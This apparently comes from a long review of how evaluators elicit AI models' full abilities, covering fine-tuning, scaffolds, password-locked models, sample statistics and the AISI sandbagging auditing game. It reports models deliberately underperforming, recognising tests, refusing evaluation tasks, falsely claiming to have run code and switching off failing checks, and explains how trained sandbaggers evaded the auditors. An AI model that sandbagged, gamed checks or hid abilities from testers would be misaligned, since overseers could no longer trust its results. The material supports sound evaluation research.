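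It is debatable whether PaLM already had the mathematical ability or learned it during the extra training, because that training used a large dataset and about a tenth as much compute as pretraining. Most of the other fine-tuning in the review used less than 1% of pretraining compute. When the training is cheap, the distinction matters little for judging risk, because a criminal who can add an ability for a small sum is about as dangerous as one who finds it already there.

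Fine-tuning can cost very little compared with training a frontier model. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. At that price, fine-tuning with 1% as much compute would cost $500,000, and fine-tuning with 0.01% would cost $5,000. These figures exclude labour, which can cost more than the compute. The mathematics method described above relied on 800,000 human judgements about individual steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours even at five seconds each.

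A model can also do better by making more attempts. AlphaCode, Google DeepMind's system for programming competitions, generates many possible programs and discards those that fail the example tests in the question. A small version that generated a million programs per problem beat a version that had used about 100 times more training compute but generated only a thousand. The method works because the example tests remove most of the bad programs. Newer models can also use extra computation to reason before they answer, as Gemini 3.6 Flash did on the exam by Kelly and colleagues.

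Several models can also work on a problem together. The AI Security Institute lists arrangements in which copies of a model criticise or debate one another's answers. The groups can be very large. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a Scientific American report that the solution took 10,000 AI agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing, which few outside testers could afford.

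Testers cannot try all of these possibilities, because people can combine them. Ten options each for the wording, tools, scaffold, extra training, effort and number of agents would make a million combinations. Additions also do not reliably improve results. When the AlphaCode team added six refinements to a model one after another, the share of problems it solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2%. A team that had stopped after the third refinement would have concluded that refinements made almost no difference.

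The results can also go out of date. Davidson and colleagues note that an enhancement often starts to work only once models are large enough. So a scaffold that did nothing for last year's model may work well with this year's, and testers who discarded it would have to try it again. All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can, but a model may underperform on purpose.

### Is it worth five to twenty times the compute?

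The AI Security Institute has written that, according to research, elicitation can improve performance as much as "increasing training compute between five and twenty times". The figures probably come from Davidson and colleagues, whose finding was somewhat different. Most of the enhancements they studied improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than five times, and some as much as increasing it more than twenty times, so twenty was not an upper limit.

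Even so, a gain of 20 does not make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times more compute. Extra pretraining tends to help with nearly everything, whereas a calculator helps with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues also looked at InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model with further training to follow instructions. They estimated a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions, but found no gain on many other language tests.

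The very large figures also depend on doubtful assumptions. For the mathematics version of PaLM, a direct comparison with the larger model gives a gain of at least 67 on one set of hard problems. An estimate that assumes scores rise steadily with each multiplication of compute gives 1,700. If the model also answers each question many times and submits its most common answer, the same calculation gives 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. They say they lack confidence in the individual figures but find the overall pattern informative.

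The review contains no new experiments. Its results come from papers that mostly introduced a new technique, and researchers are more likely to publish a technique that works, so the typical attempt to improve a model probably achieves less than the review suggests. However, a person looking for a dangerous ability needs only one technique that works, and can start with those that others have already shown to be good.

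The review is also three years old, and its figures describe models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations. Developers have since built several of the techniques into their products. Many current models reason step by step without being asked, so asking them to probably helps much less than it once did. The total room for improvement may not have shrunk, however, because current models can also use more tools and work for longer than those of 2023. Davidson and colleagues left open how the gains would change as models grew and how much several techniques could achieve together.

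Testers could also use compute-equivalent gain to forecast the abilities of later models. If a scaffold makes today's model perform like one trained with ten times more compute, today's model with the scaffold offers a preview of a later model without it. On that one programming benchmark, GPT-3.5 with LATS would have given a fair idea of GPT-4's performance. The AI Security Institute thinks that elicitation shows promise as a cheap way to predict future abilities. But the preview covers only the tasks that testers try, and people will build scaffolds for the later model too.

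### Questions nobody has asked

Some abilities stay unknown because nobody has asked the model to use them. On 6 October 2026, for example, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), the manuscripts form 372 sets of related results, which can include a main finding, supporting arguments or alternative proofs.

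During testing, the model attempted about 4,000 research problems and made progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it attempted.

OpenAI did very little to obtain most of these results. In *OpenAI maths release*, Constantin (2026) reported for the technology news site The Next Web that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, OpenAI could have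 tried all 4,000 problems for about $400,000 to $4 million.

This is a good example of finding abilities by asking, because OpenAI could not tell which of the 4,000 problems its model could solve until it posed them. For most of the successes, OpenAI needed no new training, large team of agents or long search for the right wording. The model could not have copied published solutions, because the problems were open. The successes were also varied, and only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, in which the model disproves a general claim by finding a case where it fails.

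The 372 results are a lower limit on what the model can do with these problems. Almost all of them came from single prompts, and the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem the month before with far more effort. Constantin notes that two of the October results also departed from the standard procedure. One is a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues take OpenAI's remark about the procedure to mean that this theorem needed much more than three hours of computing. A second prompt or more computing might therefore have produced results on some of the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no reported progress.

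Mathematics is unusually easy to search in this way. Mathematicians have spent decades writing down problems they cannot solve, so the questions already existed. Checking the answers is also comparatively easy. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Even so, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it.

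A similar search for dangerous abilities would be less thorough and give less certain results, because testers have no comparable set of ready-made questions and cannot check most of the answers by computer.

The October release is weaker evidence that models have important abilities that go unnoticed for a long time. The model was new, and OpenAI found the results while still evaluating it. The model may have gained the skill in its latest training, in which case the skill had gone unnoticed for weeks at most. To find out whether an older model already had the same ability, OpenAI would have to give that model the same 4,000 problems, with the same prompts and computing effort, and compare the results.

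The company's earlier announcements do not settle the question. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer of 2026, described ten results by an internal version of the company's next major model, Astra. It also mentioned a result shared in May, when an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points during an evaluation.

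The number of results rose from one in May to ten in the summer and 372 in October. This is not clear evidence of a steep rise in ability, because the models were changing during those months and OpenAI may also have been asking more questions. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that the summer release did not say how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve. Without that number, nobody can compare the summer success rate with the 9% in October.

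Cases where the method changes but the model stays the same are better evidence of hidden ability. GPT-3.5 overtook GPT-4 on the programming benchmark after its users put a scaffold around it without further training, so the improvement could not have come from new weights. The corresponding test for mathematics would be to go back to a model that has been in public use for at least a year and ask it questions that nobody asked it at the time.

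## How do evaluators try to bring out a model's full ability?

Evaluators can rarely test a model on the harm that worries them, such as an attack on a working hospital's network. Instead, they set safer tasks that need similar skills, try to get the model's best performance on them, and use the scores to estimate how dangerous the model would be in the wrong hands. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, divides this work into four steps: choosing a measure of risk, building a stand-in task, eliciting the model's best performance on it, and extrapolating from the task to the risk.

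### From a threat to a set of tasks

An evaluation starts with a threat scenario, which sets out who might do harm, what resources they have and what the model would add. For example, a gang of three competent programmers might use a model to find exploitable flaws in hospital software. A suitable measure of risk would be the number of flaws they could find in a month. For a model that sabotages its own developer, Redwood Research suggests counting the backdoors (hidden ways into a system) that the model inserts into company code each month.

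The evaluators then need tasks that stand in for the threat. For the gang, they might plant flaws in some programs and ask the model to find them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from government bodies for outside testers, says evaluators should define exactly what they want to measure before they choose a test. Tasks that are far too easy or too hard can't distinguish between models, and a model that met the questions in training may score higher than it would on new ones. Evaluators who rely on automatic marking also tend to test whatever a computer can mark. A computer can easily mark a multiple-choice quiz on security terms, but a model could pass it without being able to find a single flaw.

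*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a biology test that OpenAI built. Scientists with PhDs wrote up laboratory procedures they had used themselves and that could not be found online. They wrote three questions about each procedure. In each question, they introduced an error, described the result, and asked what had gone wrong. OpenAI kept 52 of the procedures. The questions are harmless in themselves, but anyone trying to make a biological weapon would also have to work out why an experiment had failed.

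A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Twelve specialists answered one question about each procedure in OpenAI's test, and the company set its expert baseline at the 80th percentile of their scores. On another test, with long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the approximate expert baseline was 20%, so a model that scores 25% has done well even though the figure looks low.

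Evaluators also need to know how the model performs before they try to improve its performance. In its protocol, the AI Security Institute asks researchers to establish a baseline, decide on the type of analysis, and run a small pilot study. A pilot can expose a broken tool before anyone has spent much money. It can also expose a faulty copy of the model, since companies that host a model may run it with compressed weights or a wrong setting. Evaluators can check for this by comparing their early scores with the developer's published scores.

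### Searching for the best settings

Researchers at the AI Security Institute try out prompts, tools and scaffolds, fix glaring failures, and make sure the model uses its tools properly. They report which attempts helped and which didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the unsuccessful ones. The institute calls elicitation part science and part craft, and a method that works on one model or task often doesn't work on another.

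Trying many settings can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 prompts on 20 questions each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 30%. The scores will still vary by luck. If the results are independent, there is a 91% chance that the model will score 50% or higher with at least one prompt.

The remedy is to hold some tasks back. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the tasks into three sets: two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning the prompts and other settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the final set while tuning. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, since each set just needs to be large enough.

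Evaluators should try harder when the threat scenario involves an intelligence service than when it involves an amateur. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to judge what a model would offer each kind of actor, so one model may need several tests with different levels of help.

Redwood Research describes the evaluators as a red team that stands in for the attackers. The team's result is a safe upper estimate only if the team is at least as capable as those attackers. For example, 100 full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than lone-wolf terrorists. But no team can match all public AI researchers, and an attacker can use whatever those researchers publish after the tests. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the tests as new techniques appear and respond to the results.

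The computing budget matters too. Evaluators usually cap how long a model can work on a task, and until recently this made little difference, because most models stopped making progress early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that newer models could make good use of much larger budgets. When AISI raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), they solved a further 8% or so of its tasks. A run at the higher cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so even an attacker with little money could afford one.

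AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends plotting the score against the computing budget. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability. Extra computing helps most where the model can check its own work, for example by running code. On a test of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

### Which methods recover a hidden ability?

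Evaluators normally can't tell how much ability they have missed, because they don't know the model's true level. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers got round this by training models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. They could measure the true ability with the password, then try to recover it without the password. Fine-tuning on a small number of good worked examples was often enough, even when the examples came from a narrower field than the test. Reinforcement learning, which needs only someone who can judge the answers, also worked in many cases but was less reliable.

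Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared more methods in The Elicitation Game (2025). They used ordinary password-locked models and a tougher kind made with circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce unwanted output. They tested both kinds on programming problems and on multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction. On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but activation steering, which adds a pattern to the network's internal activity while it runs, did not. Combinations of prompting techniques worked better than single ones. On the programming problems, only further training recovered the ability of the tougher models, and no prompt did.

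The difference between the two tests probably comes from the length of the answers. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, while a working program needs hundreds of correct steps in a row, any of which the lock can disrupt. Most of the abilities that worry governments are more like writing a program. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend that evaluators fine-tune the model where possible and otherwise combine prompting techniques. Many outside testers lack the access they need to fine-tune.

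Two later studies suggest the same thing, although both concern hidden behaviours rather than abilities. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested ways to get a model to report its own hidden habit of switching into French. The best form of steering produced a correct report in 8% of cases, on a measure that allowed five tries, while a training-based method did so in 89%.

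Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, gave five models bad habits, such as leaving out obvious risks, that appeared only when the models read that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting techniques, each tested with 100 answers per model, could not distinguish these models from harmless ones. The team then trained a small share of each model's weights on examples of the bad habit, and the models that already had it learned it faster. The method also worked on a model with a bad habit the team had not planted, falsely claiming to have run computer code. Training only 5% of the adjustable weights brought this model to 64% of the level that full training produced, compared with zero for two behaviours that an earlier search had failed to find in it. The team has not yet compared the method with others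 in a realistic audit.

Fine-tuning may also teach a model a new ability instead of revealing an existing one, as it perhaps did with PaLM's mathematics. The amount of training needed helps evaluators tell which happened. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights, out of the billions in a typical model, recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Training thousands or tens of thousands of weights recovered 95%. The experiments in *Bits That Count* (2026) indicate that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to the same level, and sometimes only a single example. If an ability appears after so little training, the model very probably had most of it already. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026)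 points out that people with few resources may also be able to bring out such abilities.

The password experiments may overstate or understate how well all the methods work, because a lock that researchers train into a model may not resemble the natural reasons an ability stays hidden, or the behaviour of a model that deliberately underperforms.

### A developer's worst-case test of its own model

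In 2025, before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it by training it further. They assumed the attacker was an expert who had a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss with OpenAI's most effective in-house methods to make it perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

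In biology the training made a large difference. On the long questions about creating biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline of 20%. Testing only the release version would not have shown how much the model knew. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. In tests with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk.

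The training hardly helped in cybersecurity. The model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Three other techniques each added at most four percentage points. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps, no model completed any task without hints.

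These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The study's main strength is that few attackers in 2025 could have trained the model better than the company that made it. But Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple scaffolds and had no training examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, so they may have underestimated the worst case. They also did not retrain rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. And they warned that comparing each release with existing models can miss a series of small increases that add up to a dangerous level. Models have improved so much since then that the study's method is now more useful than its scores.

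### How many runs are enough?

A model doesn't do the same thing every time, so evaluators run each task repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so most evaluators who tried ten runs would never see it succeed. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

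Evaluators can also work out how much a row of failures rules out. They look for the success rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the success rate, and beyond about 30 runs it is close to 3/n.

| Runs, all failures | Chance of this if the true success rate is 1% | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
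|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 30 | 74% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% |

After ten failures, the true success rate could therefore still be as high as about one in four. Lowering that upper bound to less than 1% takes 299 failures in a row. At $10 a run, that would cost about $3,000 for one task and $120,000 for a set of 40. AISI acknowledged that its study of computing budgets had too few runs to estimate true success rates precisely.

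Adding up failures across tasks doesn't solve the problem. If a model fails ten times on each of 40 tasks, it has failed 400 times, and if every task were equally hard, the upper bound on its success rate would be 0.7%. But tasks differ in difficulty, so the model might still be able to solve one of the 40 a quarter of the time.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a model makes the same mistake every time, both the evaluator and the attacker gain less from repeated attempts than the table indicates. The bound applies only to the settings tested, so evaluators often learn more from 30 runs with each of ten approaches than from 300 runs with one.

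Wallace and colleagues applied this reasoning to gpt-oss by fitting a curve to its results on professional-level hacking puzzles. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone privately searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network probably could not.

### Reading what the model did

A score doesn't show why a model failed, so evaluators read the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that attempted 40 professional-level security puzzles ten times each and scored unexpectedly low. In several transcripts, the model had declined a key step, often calling it "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. The team searched all the transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous",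 but this missed many refusals because models phrase them in so many ways. The model probably scored low partly because it was unwilling to complete some of the puzzles.

METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed rules for handling a model's failures in tests. It calls a failure spurious if the failure has little to do with ability and one simple fix would work for nearly all tasks. Examples include refusals, crashes and bugs that cut off the instructions. METR recommends that evaluators fix the problem and run the task again, or count the task as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea, there is no obvious fix and the failure is real. Under METR's rules, evaluators should try to overcome real failures on practice tasks but count them as failures in the final test.

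Some failures fit neither description, because fixing them on one task makes the model worse at another. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes, but if it checks less, it will make more mistakes on other tasks. METR lets evaluators patch these failures or treat them as real after a reasonable effort to fix them. It called its rules informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

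Because nobody can read thousands of long transcripts in full, Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling both passes and failures, then looking for oddities, such as a model that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Very quick successes are also suspicious, because the model may have looked up the answer online, switched off the check it was failing, or found a leftover solution file. The model's written reasoning is especially useful because, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), it often shows what the model intends to do before it acts.

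### From a score to a judgement of risk

A model that completes a task has shown it has the ability, once evaluators have ruled out shortcuts and lucky guesses, but a model can fail for reasons other than lacking the ability. For example, Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on industrial control equipment. The institute pointed out that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary computer systems in the same network.

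A failure is still evidence that the model lacks an ability, and it is stronger evidence when the test is better. Suppose evaluators start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability. If their test would bring out the ability 80% of the time, a failure lowers that probability to 17%. If a careless test would bring it out only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to 41%. A genuine success raises it to 100% in either case. Evaluators seldom know how sensitive their test is, but they can get a rough idea by trying it on a password-locked model, as METR recommends.

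This asymmetry can reverse when evaluators use a task to judge a real threat. A model that breaks into a small simulated network may still be unable to break into a large company, whose systems are more complex. But if it fails on the simulated network even after thorough elicitation, it probably can't attack the company either. Wallace and colleagues took poor scores on their cyber tests as a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself.

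Because someone may later get a better result from the same model, METR wants evaluators to add a safety margin to the score. It also wants them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally to have another team then try to find one. According to the online post *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, weak elicitation is fine while models are still far from dangerous, as long as the developer is doing the full evaluation well by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. But a developer using weak elicitation may misjudge how far away the threshold is.

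### What published papers leave out

Anyone who relies on a published test needs to know which model the researchers used and how they elicited its performance. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to extract these details from 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. Among papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 2.2% of abstracts stated whether this reasoning was turned on.

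The full texts, available for about a quarter of the papers, reported test settings more often, but most still left them out. Of the relevant papers, 21.2% stated the reasoning mode, 5.6% stated whether the model had tools, and 18.4% gave the date of the test. Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2%, gave all the settings that applied. That share has risen from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3% for those from 2026. So when a paper reports that a model failed, readers usually can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or was tested without its reasoning mode or tools.

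Many papers don't identify the model they tested. In 995 papers from 2025 and 2026, the strongest model tested was apparently GPT-3.5 or older. Only 207 of these named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the rest referred to "ChatGPT" without a version, which Gringras and Salahshoor assumed meant GPT-3.5.

They also estimated how far the tested models were behind the best ones available at the time. For the median paper, the gap was about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it has been growing. This figure relies on guesses about when the tests took place, and among papers that gave a date, the gap was a third as large. Despite the gap, about half of the abstracts drew a conclusion about AI in general.

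A missing detail doesn't show that researchers ran a test badly, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with a newer model. They also expected to find weaker models in papers with negative conclusions than in papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference.

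## Can a model mislead the people who test it?

A model's behavior during a test can make the result wrong, even when the test is carefully designed. Four things commonly distort scores, though not all in the same direction.

| | What happens | Effect on a test of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines the task | The model looks weaker than it is |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately does worse than it could | The model looks weaker than it is |
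| Evaluation awareness | The model recognises the situation as a test | None by itself, but it can lead to sandbagging or cheating |
| Cheating | The model reaches the goal by a route the task does not allow | The model looks stronger than it is, unless the evaluators notice |

Refusal is usually the easiest to spot, but evaluators still have to decide how to score it. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused nearly all of the biology and cybersecurity questions it was given by the testing company Vals AI. Vals AI published one set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure and another that included the answers of Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over on sensitive topics. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, published scores that combined both models' answers, with Opus 4.8 answering about 8% of the tasks. These scores are useful to a customer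 who wants to know what the product will do, but they reveal little about how much biology the underlying model knows.

### Sandbagging with and without instructions

The simplest way to study sandbagging is to tell a model to do badly on certain questions and compare its scores with and without the instruction. Researchers can also train a model to underperform, as they did with the password-locked models. Both methods show that a model can underperform, but not whether it would do so without being told or trained to.

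Other experiments give the model a reason to underperform without telling it to. For example, a model taking a test may find a document in which its developers say they will remove the skill being tested if it scores too well. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which some frontier models underperformed strategically without being told to. These experiments are closer to what evaluators worry about, although the researchers still invented the situation.

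Sandbagging can also lower a model's score without any plan on the model's part, sometimes by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer that tries to remove a dangerous skill but only suppresses it. Training a model not to refuse may have a similar result if the model does tasks badly instead of openly declining them. A dishonest developer could also train a model to do badly on safety tests.

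### Looking for suspicious mistakes

Psychologists have a test for patients who may be faking a memory problem. A patient who doesn't know the answers to multiple-choice questions should do about as well as someone guessing. A patient who does much worse must know many of the right answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser would average 25 and score 10 or less about once in 7,000 tests.

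*Below-Chance Blindness* tried the psychologists' test on small language models instructed to underperform. The models mostly favoured certain positions in the list of options, regardless of content, rather than avoiding the right answers. If the right answers are spread evenly over the positions, a model that always picks E will score about as well as a guesser, so the test will not detect it.

A model that deliberately underperforms may still be detectable if it favours some answer positions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that, in the same pilot, Llama-3-8B chose option E or F for 58% of its answers when told to underperform. Evaluators could look for this pattern even when the score looks normal. But Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024 that was following a crude instruction, and a more sophisticated model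 could also imitate an ordinary spread of answers.

### AISI's auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, ran a harder trial of detection methods. AISI explained that the exercise adapts a practice from cybersecurity. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks. The blue team did not know how many models were sandbagging or how the red team had made them do so.

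Two of the five were sandbaggers, both made from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a fairly large open model. The red team trained them to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unless they received a password. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, and its password was a string of symbols that had not appeared in its original training. Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and its password was an indent of two spaces, instead of the usual four, in the list of available tools.

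To provoke false alarms, the red team also gave some models odd habits that did not affect their scores. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each harmless model was. It also had to back its accusations with evidence a referee found clear enough.

In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how confident the team was that each model was sandbagging.

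| Model | What it really was | Confidence after phase one | Confidence after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

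After phase one the blue team was right only about Oak. It even wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. After phase two it was right about Cedar and Maple but had switched to the wrong answer about Oak, so it still did worse than a coin toss would on average. The exact percentages mean little, because the rules rewarded confident answers, but it is clear enough that the blue team was suspicious of almost every model except the one that was hiding the most.

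Reading transcripts failed because the red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, and its mistakes looked like that model's. An AI agent helping the blue team found Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test suspiciously close to half. Yew was a copy of a model the blue team already trusted, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected the larger model to do better, so Yew's ordinary failures looked deliberate.

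The blue team also tried a range of prompts, expecting a sandbagger to improve more than a harmless model. But harmless models often improved just as much, sometimes in response to text unrelated to the task. Different models responded to different prompts, so the team could not use the trusted model to learn how much improvement was normal.

Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, were more promising. The blue team trained its probes on the difference between a model playing an honest character and the same model playing a dishonest one. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the probe for Oak did not work properly. The team therefore gave little weight to the warning about Cedar, which was correct. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head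 functional networks* (2026), which reviews later work, also reports that probes work better on some models than on others and work poorly on kinds of deception they were not built for.

### How much training recovers

In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned every model except Yew. Each time, it trained the model on a single correct solution from a stronger model, then tested it on the same kind of task. Cedar scored higher than it had with the password on every task where the team tried this. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking puzzles, but when Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

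Oak's password added only 13 points, so the training had recovered the hidden ability and then added to it. Some of the extra gain may come from the team keeping whichever version of the trained model scored highest on the test itself. The extra gain matters little for judging risk, since anybody who can fine-tune the model can get the higher score too. But it makes the training a poor way to prove that a model was sandbagging. Baobab, which was hiding nothing, also gained 10 points on the science test. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in its example.

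For Oak, the example also had to come from the right task. Oak hid its ability narrowly, and examples from other tasks did not improve its hacking score, which is why the blue team cleared it. Cedar hid its ability broadly, and training it on one science question also improved its hacking score by 17%. Training the models not to refuse did not help with either sandbagger. An evaluator who suspects a model of hiding a particular biology skill therefore needs a good example of that skill, which may be hard to obtain if the skill is dangerous or if no other model has it.

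Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers routinely train models on the evaluated task to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. They warn that a model that underperforms because of its own goals may be harder to bring to full performance, and such a model might also resist the training.

Every model that sandbagged in the game had been made to do so, so the game provides almost no evidence about how common sandbagging is. It was also limited to one blue team, ten models (counting an easier practice round) and tests with clear right answers. Because the behaviour was trained in directly, the models didn't need to plan it in their written reasoning. A model that sandbagged without such training might write its plan down, and Taylor and colleagues think that basic monitoring would probably catch today's models. But the game does weaken one argument for thinking that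 sandbagging is rare, namely that evaluators have seldom caught a model doing it in ordinary tests. Capable people with 160 hours missed Cedar, and ordinary evaluators often have less time.

### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

A model can underperform specifically on tests only if it can detect that it is being tested. Sometimes a password or a layout signals the test, as with Oak. But a model may also infer from the situation that it is being tested. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus came across an out-of-place sentence in a long document and suggested that someone had put it there "to test if I was paying attention".

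Researchers measure a model's ability to recognize a test in three main ways. They ask the model directly whether a conversation is a test, search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or look for signs of recognition in its internal activity.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models directly which were which. Each model answered up to five questions about every record, and the record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The main result is the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

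The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did best in their family. Part of Anthropic's rise is probably due to model size rather than release date, because Haiku is its small model and Opus a large one.

These figures depend on details of the method. Using the same questions for every model lowered some results by up to 0.08. A different mix of real conversations could also change the ranking, because all the models in one check found those with Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can spot a test when asked to look for one, which is very different from wondering about it in the middle of a task.

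### How the rates have changed

In October 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested, and had told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Li and colleagues report that such remarks became more common during the model's training, rising from 20% to 80% on one of Anthropic's measures. Anthropic then withheld the full results of a test of Claude Haiku 4.5 in scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the model had recognised the scenarios so often that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its real behaviour.

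Removing the remarks from the training data may not be enough. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research described filtering out every training example that contained the remarks, but the rate still rose during a very short training period.

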